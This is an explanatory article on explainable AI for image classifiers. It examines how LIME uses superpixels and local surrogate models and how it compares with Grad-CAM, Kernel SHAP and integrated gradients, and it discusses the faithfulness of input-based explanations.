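# Explaining image classifiers from the outside: superpixels, local surrogate models and the debate over input-based explanation

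## What it means to explain an image classifier, and in which terms

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "wolf", "husky" or "electric guitar". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose millions of numerical settings come from training on labelled photographs. No programmer wrote the rule that such a network uses to tell a wolf from a husky. When a network makes a mistake, or a hospital considers relying on one, people want to know why it gave the answer it did. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to answer that question, but they disagree about which terms an explanation should use. Some point to the parts of the picture that affected the score, while others describe what happened inside the network between the picture and the score.

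### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The set of all possible arrays is the classifier's input space. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks*, write a classifier for greyscale images of $N \times N$ pixels as a function

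$$f: \mathbb{R}^{N \times N} \to \mathbb{R}^{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of categories. The function takes an image $x$ to the scores $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$. A final step usually rescales the scores so that each lies between 0 and 1 and all of them sum to 1, like probabilities.

An image classifier's layers turn pixels into scores. In a convolutional network, the type that Ayyar and colleagues survey, the early layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The network sets the negative numbers in the grid to zero, shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes the result to the next round of filters. The last layers combine everything into $C$ scores. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The term "internal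 features" covers whatever one might pick out among them: neurons, layers, directions in activation space (weighted combinations of many neurons), and the circuits that connect them.

Explaining one decision means accounting for the score that a trained network gives a single photograph. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-hoc explanation because it starts after training. The paper contrasts it with the intrinsic approach, in which engineers design a model so that its structure explains it, as the branches of a decision tree do.

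Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that the field has no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. They had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, and only 11% contained a formal definition of any explanatory goal. Some existing definitions partly settle, without argument, which terms an explanation should use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that switches off patches of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. They define explaining a prediction as presenting words or images that convey how the components of the input, such as patches of an image, relate to the prediction. Under that definition, an account of the network's circuits counts as an explanation only to the extent that it relates those patches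 to the prediction.

### Access, terms and question

Anyone explaining a decision has to settle what they can look at, what the explanation will be about, and what they want to know. Participants in the debate often merge these choices.

Access is the most practical of them. A customer who uses a classifier through a web service typically has black-box access, meaning she can only submit pictures and read the scores. The engineer who trained the network has white-box access, and can also read its weights, activations and gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one number, such as the "wolf" score, changes when another, such as the brightness of one pixel, changes slightly.

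The terms of an explanation are the things it refers to, such as parts of the input image or features inside the classifier. A region explanation gives the contribution of each part of the image to the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists parts of several sizes: single pixels, patches, superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, treated as one unit) and the outlines of whole objects. An internal explanation describes how the classifier's internal features produced the output.

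Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, separate what a network has learned to do from how it does it. Answering the "what" question means finding properties of the function from inputs to outputs. Their example is the rule that rotating an image does not change the classifier's output. Such a rule can be tested without opening the network, by rotating many images and counting how often the output changes. The error rate measures how good the rule is. The "how" question concerns the mechanism that gives the function this property. Two pocket calculators can return identical sums although one carries digits and the other looks the answers up in a stored table, so the owner cannot work out which one she has from the sums alone.

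The "how" question always has a complete answer, which is to write out every step of the network's computation on the image. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. It is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but it is almost always too long to be useful. White-box access therefore does not settle how a network works, because a usable answer still requires choosing the terms in which to compress the computation.

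The word "what" causes some confusion. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides an explanation of a network's mechanism into a "what", the algorithm the network carries out, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Both belong to Fong and Vedaldi's "how", and Fong and Vedaldi's usage matters for the debate over image regions.

### Where the choices come apart

Much of the literature does not fit a simple division in which people with black-box access describe image regions and learn what the function does, while people with white-box access describe neurons and learn how the function does it.

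Take Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used ways of explaining convolutional networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between high-level content and information about position. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ (taken before the final rescaling), the method computes the gradient of the score with respect to every entry of every map, and averages over the $Z$ positions in each map:

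$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how much feature map $k$ matters for class $c$. The method then adds the maps up in proportion to their weights and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For AlexNet and VGG, two standard networks of the time, this gives a 14 by 14 grid of numbers, which one stretches over the photograph as a coarse heatmap. The numbers are computed from quantities inside the network, but the heatmap doesn't show those quantities separately, because the sum over $k$ merges the contributions of all the feature maps. A viewer learns that the region around the cat raised the "cat" score but cannot recover which maps were responsible. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found the result very similar to an occlusion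 map, which one makes by sliding a blank square across the picture and recording how far the score falls. Occlusion needs only black-box access. In that example, white-box access made the explanation faster to compute, by orders of magnitude according to Selvaraju and colleagues, but left its content much the same.

Fong and Vedaldi's method is a mixed case. It searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, makes the class score collapse. They present it as a way to explain any black box, but the search runs by gradient descent, typically for 300 rounds, and each round needs a gradient from the network, so a customer of the web service could not run it as described. The method therefore requires white-box access, gives its explanation in terms of image regions and addresses the question "what".

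The mixture also occurs the other way round, when researchers describe something internal by means of pictures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) observes that most explanations of single neurons are "input-based". They approximate the function from an input to the activation of one unit,

$$x \to f_k^{0:l}(x)$$

where the right-hand side is the activation of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. In practice a researcher can show the network thousands of photographs, pick out those that excite the neuron most, and write down what they have in common, perhaps "dog snouts". She has treated the neuron as a small black box and asked a "what" question about it. Her description names an internal feature in words that anyone who has seen a dog can follow. It does not yet explain a decision, though. Selvaraju and colleagues make this point about a related technique, the synthesis of artificial images that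 excite a unit as strongly as possible: such images characterise the model as a whole and leave the prediction for a particular photograph unexplained. For that, one would also have to know that the snout neuron was active on this photograph and that its activity raised the score.

Black-box access can even yield something resembling an answer to "how". Ayyar and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained a decision tree to imitate a network using only pairs of inputs and outputs. A person can read the steps the tree takes, but good imitation does not establish that the network takes the same steps. That inference requires what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published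 tests of explanations rely on this assumption, and they leave its merits for others to discuss, but the example of the pocket calculators is a reason to doubt it.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it shows how an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. They selected the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Suppose it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A heatmap over the dog's muzzle and ears would be plausible,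 because a person would look there, but unfaithful, because the animal made no difference to the answer. A heatmap over the snow would be faithful, but a viewer who assumes that a wolf detector responds to wolves might well dismiss it as a fault in the explanation software.

A viewer's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in the test, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people work better with the explanation than without it does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make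 better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

"What the model does" can mean what it predicts or how it reaches that prediction. Fong and Vedaldi measure faithfulness by how accurately an explanatory rule predicts the classifier's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term for how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. A region explanation can predict outputs well without describing that process, so a critic who calls one unfaithful should say which standard it fails.

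By either standard, faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two disagree. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or neighbourhood of similar inputs. People also usually want more than faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, she learns nothing from the heatmap about the diagnosis or what to do next.

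### The disputed claim

The claim at issue is this: *a good explanation must be stated in parts of the input that a person can perceive.*

The requirement that an explanation use features people can perceive is stronger than anything in the LIME paper, though it originates there. Ribeiro and colleagues require a representation that people can understand, regardless of the features the model actually uses. A companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), counts it as an advantage that the explanation and the model need not share their features. But understanding is a looser requirement than perception, because an engineer may understand a feature that nobody can see. The LIME paper also acknowledges that what is interpretable depends on the audience.

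Many people find region explanations useful without thinking that every good explanation must be one. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution methods, which score parts of the input. Among the conference papers, 18% were about feature attribution and heatmaps, 19% about internal mechanisms and 31% about explanations by concepts (the categories overlap). The survey is small and its respondents may not be typical, but it gives no sign that region explanations have fallen out of use as research attention has spread to other kinds.

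The disputed claim is that the terms of an explanation must lie in the input and must be perceptible. A person can accept either requirement and reject the other.

Someone who requires only that an explanation refer to something "in the input" would allow it to cite a faint pattern of pixel values that no one can see. The reason to take this position seriously is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gives a wrong output. An altered photograph of a cup may still look ordinary, while the classifier's score for "cup" falls sharply because of a change in the pixels that a person looking at the picture could not point to.

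Someone who accepts only the "perceptible" half of the claim would allow an explanation that uses the snout neuron. The neuron is not part of the photograph, but a person can see the snouts that excite it. Different evidence therefore bears on each half of the claim. Proof that networks rely on invisible patterns (non-robust features are the main candidates) would count against "perceptible" but not against "in the input", because those patterns are still in the pixels.

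## How LIME explains a prediction with superpixels and a local surrogate model

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, produces region explanations using only black-box access to the classifier. Its explanations satisfy both halves of the disputed claim because they identify patches of the input image that a person can see. LIME fits a simple model, called the local surrogate model, to the classifier's scores. This model approximates the classifier only on variations of one photograph.

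### The procedure

Let $x$ be the photograph and $f(x)$ the classifier's score for a single category, such as "parrot". To explain several categories, LIME fits a separate surrogate model for each.

LIME first divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the first theoretical analysis of LIME for images, describes how the standard software does this by default. It uses an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour and two for position) and groups the points into dense clusters. The photographs in the paper had about 60 superpixels on average. A different segmentation algorithm would draw different boundaries, which would change the regions the explanation can refer to.

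The software then draws random masks. A mask $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ has a one for every superpixel that stays and a zero for every superpixel that goes. To turn a mask into a picture, the software needs a replacement picture $\bar{x}$, which holds the replacement value for every pixel. If pixel $u$ lies in superpixel $j$, its value in the masked picture is

$$x^z_u = z_j\, x_u + (1 - z_j)\, \bar{x}_u$$

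so the pixel keeps its own value when $z_j = 1$ and takes the replacement value when $z_j = 0$.

The classifier scores every masked picture. In an example from XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a network gives a photograph of a parrot a score of 0.833. Switching off the patches containing the parrot's head lowers the score to 0.648, while switching off less important patches changes it little or not at all.

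An occlusion map uses queries like these, blanking one region at a time. LIME blanks many at once, which helps when the evidence in a picture is redundant. If a network can recognise a parrot from either eye, hiding one eye doesn't change the prediction, so an occlusion map will show the eyes as unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues ran into this problem with text. They trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, so they knew which words a correct explanation should list. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often didn't change the prediction. Because these classifiers were small and used only a handful of words, the 90% figure is weak evidence about deep networks and photographs.

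Some masked pictures resemble the original more than others do, so the software gives each one a weight that falls as more patches go missing. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the presence of superpixel $j$ adds to the score. Finally, the software displays the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients and hides the rest. It can also show the most negative ones in another colour, to mark patches that lower the score.

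Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a score of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, so its top answer was wrong. The patches LIME picked out for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which the two kinds of guitar share. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such an explanation can increase trust in a network even when its answer is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable. In 2016, an explanation took about ten minutes to compute, nearly all of it spent querying the network.

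### The objective, and how the software departs from it

The 2016 paper states the method as an optimisation problem. Let $G$ be a family of models simple enough to show to a person. The explanation of $x$ is the member of $G$ that solves

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier near $x$, and the penalty $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The sum expresses a trade, since a more complicated surrogate can imitate the classifier better but is harder to read. Decision trees would qualify as members of $G$, with their depth as the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues worked with linear models and a weighted squared loss:

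$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x^z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x^z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the original and the masked picture, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME's penalty is zero for a model that uses at most $K$ superpixels and infinite for any other.

Finding the exact best set of $K$ superpixels out of 60 would mean trying an enormous number of combinations. LIME therefore uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which forces many coefficients to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ superpixels have non-zero coefficients, then refits those coefficients by ordinary least squares.

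The default software that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse differs from this at almost every step:

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Default software, according to Garreau and Mardaoui |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Draw the number of patches to keep, every number being equally likely, then pick them at random | Keep each patch with probability 1/2, independently of the others |
| Replacement value | Grey | The patch's own mean colour |
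| Weights | Distance between pictures (Euclidean distance suggested) | Cosine distance between masks, bandwidth 0.25 |
| Fit | K-Lasso, at most $K$ patches | Ridge regression on all patches |
| Masked pictures | 5,000 in a timing test and 15,000 in text experiments | 1,000 |
| Display | Positive patches, with $K = 10$ | Usually the top five positive patches |

Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which shrinks them all but sets none to zero. The default software therefore shortens the explanation only when displaying it. With 1,000 samples and fewer than 100 patches, the shrinkage is small, and Garreau and Mardaoui ignore it in their analysis.

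The changes to the masks and the weights matter more, because together they decide what "local" means. The cosine distance between a mask and the all-ones mask depends only on how many patches are off. If a fraction $t$ of them is off, the weight is

$$\psi(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1 - t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth. At the default $\nu = 0.25$ the original picture has weight 1, a picture with half its patches off has weight 0.50, and one with three quarters off has 0.14. That looks like a preference for pictures close to the original. But independent coin flips almost never produce such pictures. With 60 patches, about 97% of masks switch off between 22 and 38 of them, and the weights across that range run only from 0.72 down to 0.29. A random mask that switches off six patches or fewer turns up about once in 20 billion draws. So the default surrogate imitates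 the classifier on pictures with roughly half their patches painted over, which are a long way from the original and unlike anything in most training sets. The sampling scheme of 2016 spreads the masks evenly between nearly full and nearly empty pictures, and its surrogate comes closer to being local in the ordinary sense.

### What the coefficients converge to

The masks are random, so two runs of LIME on the same photograph give different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients approach a fixed vector $\beta^f$ as the number of masked pictures $n$ grows. This vector depends on the classifier, the photograph and the settings (the segmentation, replacement picture and bandwidth), but not on which masks were drawn. They also give a formula for $\beta^f$, which can be used to work out what coefficients LIME would give for a particular classifier without running it.

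Their theorem includes a number of samples that is sure to be enough. Suppose the scores never exceed $M$ in absolute value, and one wants the whole vector of coefficients to lie within $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The larger of the theorem's two requirements is then

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{2^{21}\, d^7 \max(M, M^2)\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}\, \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

At the default bandwidth, $4/\nu^2 = 4/0.0625 = 64$, and $e^{64}$ is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. For 60 patches, scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about $3 \times 10^{49}$ masked pictures, while the software uses 1,000. The narrow bandwidth is only part of the reason, since the requirement would still be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ without the exponential factor. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at any sample size that someone could run.

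Even so, 1,000 samples may be enough, because the bound gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum. Garreau and Mardaoui call the control it provides poor when there are many patches or the bandwidth is small. Textbook regression theory gives a much smaller estimate. With equal weights, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate misses the classifier's score by 0.2 on a typical masked picture, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.013, which is small enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.2 from noise but not one of 0.01. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples on images of handwritten digits, using simple artificial classifiers, the coefficients came out close to the limits their formula predicts.

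The formula also makes the limit linear in the model. If a classifier's score is the sum of two other scores, $f = f_1 + f_2$, then $\beta^f = \beta^{f_1} + \beta^{f_2}$. The explanation of an ensemble that averages five networks is therefore the average of their five explanations. This holds for the default software but not for the sparse fit of 2016. If $K = 1$, and $f_1$ responds only to patch A and $f_2$ only to patch B, then the explanation of $f_1$ contains A and that of $f_2$ contains B. Their sum contains both patches, but an explanation of $f_1 + f_2$ is limited to one.

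### Three rules for two patches

The general formula for $\beta^f$ is hard to read because the weights run through all of it. It becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large and every masked picture counts equally. The least-squares coefficient of patch $j$ is then the covariance between $z_j$ and the score, divided by the variance of $z_j$, which for a fair coin flip is 1/4. Writing E for the average over all masks,

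$$\beta_j = \frac{\tfrac12 E[f \mid z_j = 1] - \tfrac12 E[f]}{1/4} = 2\,\big(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\big)$$

The patch is on in half the masks, so the coefficient equals $E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f \mid z_j = 0]$. This is the average score with the patch present minus the average score with it absent, where the other patches are randomly on or off.

A detector might output 1 when patches A and B, say a bicycle's front and back wheels, are both present, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four equally likely combinations gives a 1, so $E[f] = 1/4$. When A is present, the output depends only on B, so $E[f \mid z_A = 1] = 1/2$. The coefficient of A is therefore $2(1/2 - 1/4) = 1/2$, and by symmetry B also gets 1/2.

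Suppose instead that a detector outputs 1 when A and B are both on or both off, and 0 when exactly one is on. Two of the four combinations give a 1, so $E[f] = 1/2$. With A on, the output is 1 only when B is on, so $E[f \mid z_A = 1] = 1/2$ as well. A's coefficient is therefore $2(1/2 - 1/2) = 0$, and by symmetry so is B's. Both coefficients are zero even though removing either patch from the full photograph changes the output from 1 to 0, because each patch's effect has the opposite sign when the other patch is missing and the two effects cancel in the average.

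A detector that needs only one of the two patches is a simpler case that also causes trouble. It outputs 1 on three of the four combinations, so $E[f] = 3/4$ and $E[f \mid z_A = 1] = 1$, which gives a coefficient of $2(1 - 3/4) = 1/2$.

| | Needs both A and B | Needs either A or B | Needs both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A on, B off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A off, B on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
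| A off, B off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME coefficient of each patch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Change when A alone goes from the full picture | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The detector that needs both patches and the detector that needs only one of them get identical coefficients, so a user would see the same two patches highlighted for each. Only the intercept $\beta_0$ differs (−1/4 for "both", +1/4 for "either"), and the display leaves it out. The user therefore cannot tell from the highlighted patches whether hiding the front wheel would change the answer, and would have to hide the wheel and query the classifier to find out.

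Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a linear surrogate can fail in this way. They warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the picture, and they suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the masked pictures and showing the user the result. This would work well for the both-or-neither detector, because the best linear model predicts 1/2 for every mask and explains none of the variation. For each of the other two detectors, the surrogate explains two thirds of the variation, so the result would not help her tell them apart.

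Equal weights are a fair approximation to the software's behaviour on ordinary photographs. With 60 patches and bandwidth 0.25, switching off one more patch lowers a typical mask's weight by only 5 or 6%, and the both-or-neither detector gets coefficients of about 0.03, compared with 0 under equal weights. The approximation fails when there are very few patches. If A and B made up the whole picture, the version with both patches off would get almost no weight by default, and each coefficient would be close to 1. The coefficients for A and B therefore depend on how many other patches the picture has, even though those patches have no effect on the detector's output.

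### Shapes spread over many patches

Garreau and Mardaoui study a more general form of the wheel detector. Their shape detector outputs 1 when every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is present, it touches $p$ superpixels, and the replacement value is black. The detector then fires only when all $p$ patches are on, which happens with probability $1/2^p$. Given that one of them is on, the probability is $1/2^{p-1}$. So each of the $p$ patches gets

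$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

and every other patch gets 0. The published paper reports the same value and confirms it in experiments with 1,000 samples.

When a single patch contains the whole shape, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as one would hope. Garreau and Mardaoui also regard the result for several patches as sensible, and describe the importance as evenly divided among them. But the total is not preserved, even though the detector depends on the shape just as completely in every case. Two patches get 1/2 each, for a total of 1. Four get 1/8 each, for a total of 1/2, and ten get 1/512 each, for a total of about 0.02.

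A coefficient of 1/512 would also be hard to measure. Only about one in a thousand random masks keeps all ten patches, so in a default run the estimate depends on a few images at most, and its standard error is about as large as the coefficient. The superpixel boundaries therefore strongly influence the result. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the coefficient halves if even a tiny part of the shape extends into a second patch.

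Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, keeps LIME's linear surrogate and changes the weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For a photograph, imagine starting from the replacement picture and switching the patches on one by one in random order. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it comes on. To obtain these values from a regression, Kernel SHAP gives a mask with $s$ of the $d$ patches on the weight

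$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\, (d - s)}$$

and drops the complexity penalty. The weight is infinite for the full picture and for the fully replaced one, which means that the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on both. As a result the coefficients always add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, the difference between the two scores. In the shape example each of the $p$ patches gets $1/p$, so ten patches get 1/10 each where LIME with equal weights gives 1/512. The two-patch problems remain, however. The detector that needs both patches and the one that needs either still give 1/2 to each patch, and the both-or-neither detector still gives 0, because a patch lowers the score when it comes on first and raises it by the same amount when it comes on second.

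### Linear models and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui also solve the case of a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$. If $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, the limit coefficient is

$$\beta_j^f = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

The bandwidth does not appear in this expression because the classifier is linear. Switching superpixel $j$ on changes the score by exactly this amount regardless of which other superpixels are on, so the surrogate fits perfectly and the weighting makes no difference.

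The formula includes the replacement picture, which exposes a weakness in the default software, where each hidden patch is painted with its own mean colour. A crude wolf detector, simplified from the snow-based classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained, might add up the brightness of the patches along the bottom of the photograph. Painting a patch with its mean colour leaves its total brightness unchanged, so the score is the same for every mask and LIME gives every patch a coefficient of zero, even though the bottom row determines the score entirely. If the replacement were black, the bottom patches would get large positive coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui warn more generally that a patch can matter a great deal and still get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks too much like the original.

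Real networks are not linear, but one can approximate a smooth function by a linear one and apply the formula to the approximation. Using the gradient at the photograph, the obvious choice, often works badly because a confident network's score can level off. Tiny changes to the pixels then hardly move the score, so the gradient is close to zero even for the pixels that made the score high.

Integrated gradients, a method due to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), gets around this by averaging. One fades the photograph gradually into the replacement picture, computes the gradient at each stage, and takes the mean:

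$$g_u = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big((1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integrated gradient of pixel $u$ is $(x_u - \bar{x}_u)\, g_u$. The values for all the pixels add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, because integrating the score's rate of change along the path gives its total change. In practice, a sum over a few steps approximates the integral, and Garreau and Mardaoui use 20 steps.

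If we replace $\lambda_u$ with $g_u$ in the linear formula, we can predict that LIME's coefficient for a superpixel should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels when the network is smooth. To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five superpixels under each method on 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10. They used the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0.05 for random ones. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell steadily as they added layers, reaching 0.71 for a network with 12.

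On 1,000 full-sized photographs and widely used networks, the agreement was weaker still, with an index of 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.43 means that the two lists share three patches out of five, far more than chance would produce. Patches that appeared on only one list tended to lie near those on the other. But the coefficients differed greatly in size, so the lists are similar in which patches matter, not in how much they matter. The linear approximation also gets worse as networks grow more complex, and the newest network Garreau and Mardaoui tested dates from 2018.

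The connection disappears for classifiers that are not smooth. The output of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and so are its integrated gradients. The same is true of the shape detector, though LIME ranks its patches correctly. LIME can be run on any of these models because it needs no gradient. However, it uses 1,000 queries for each explanation, while integrated gradients take 20 gradient computations and require white-box access.

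## What a superpixel can and cannot stand for

LIME returns a ranking of superpixels, so its explanations can be no more informative than the superpixels themselves. Whether a person can say what a superpixel shows depends on where its boundaries fall, and the usual algorithms draw those boundaries without any information about objects.

### How Quickshift and SLIC draw boundaries

To find dense clusters, Quickshift first estimates how many other pixels lie close to each pixel in both colour and position. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with denser surroundings. These links form a tree, which Quickshift breaks into superpixels by cutting every link longer than a set length. The user chooses that length and the size of the neighbourhood used to estimate density, but not the number of superpixels.

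SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a chosen number of patches. It spreads that many centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats until the centres settle. "Closest" combines colour and position:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{m\, d_s}{S}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in pixels, $S$ the initial spacing of the centres, and $m$ a setting that controls how much position counts.

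A photograph might show a brown dog with a white chest on a cream sofa. The photograph is 224 pixels wide and has 49 centres, so $S = 32$, and $m$ is 10. A pixel on the dog's chest lies 20 pixels from a centre on its brown flank and 20 pixels from a centre on the sofa. If the pixel's colour differs from the flank by 30 units and from the sofa by 5, then $D$ is about 31 for the flank and 8 for the sofa. SLIC therefore puts the pixel in the sofa's patch, which joins part of the dog to the sofa and separates it from the rest of the dog.

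Such errors are common in some kinds of pictures. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) found that LIME's patches often mix overlapping objects, and that zebra stripes disrupt the segmentation. In photographs of skin lesions with blurred or varied colouring, some patches contained both lesion and healthy skin. In a sharper photograph, Quickshift divided the lesion into only two patches and the surrounding skin into much smaller ones, although a dermatologist would want the most detail in the lesion.

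When a patch contains two features with opposite effects on the classifier's score, the explanation can miss both. If a classifier is linear, and a lesion raises the score by 0.3 while the skin in the same patch lowers it by 0.3, the patch gets a coefficient of zero and does not appear in the display.

### The segmentation fixes the possible answers

With $d$ superpixels and a fixed replacement picture, there are $2^d$ masked pictures. LIME queries the classifier only on a sample of these. Two classifiers that agree on all $2^d$ pictures therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, however differently they behave on other images. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, write that the choice of representation "defines the question that the explanation answers".

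Some explanations cannot be expressed in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose the "retro" score is the share of the picture that is sepia. Painting a patch grey then lowers the score by that patch's share of the area, regardless of which other patches are on, so the surrogate fits perfectly and LIME highlights the largest patches. In an old family portrait these might be a face and a coat, and a user could easily conclude that the classifier recognises old-fashioned coats. Checking the surrogate's fit would not reveal the mistake. If LIME instead replaced each patch with its mean colour, as it does by default, the patches would stay sepia and every coefficient would be zero, as with the crude wolf detector.

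This example counts against superpixels but not against either half of the disputed claim. The sepia tone is in the input and anyone can see it, so "the whole picture is brownish" would be a good explanation by both requirements, but LIME cannot express it.

Global shape causes a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises bottles only by their outline, and a photograph is divided into two patches, the bottle and the wall behind it. Sokol and Flach point out that the edge between a hidden patch and a visible one remains visible. Painting the bottle grey leaves a grey bottle shape against the wall, and painting the wall grey also leaves the bottle's outline. The outline disappears only when both patches are grey. The classifier therefore detects a bottle whenever either patch is visible, and LIME would give the wall as much weight as the bottle.

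LIME also cannot show whether a classifier uses the relations between parts, because it never moves a patch. Suppose one face detector requires the eyes to be above the mouth, while another only requires both to be present. The two give the same answer on every masked version of an ordinary portrait, so LIME cannot distinguish them. Hryniewska and colleagues describe LIME-Aleph, which Johannes Rabold and colleagues published in 2020 to address this gap. It combines LIME's patches with logical rules about how the parts relate.

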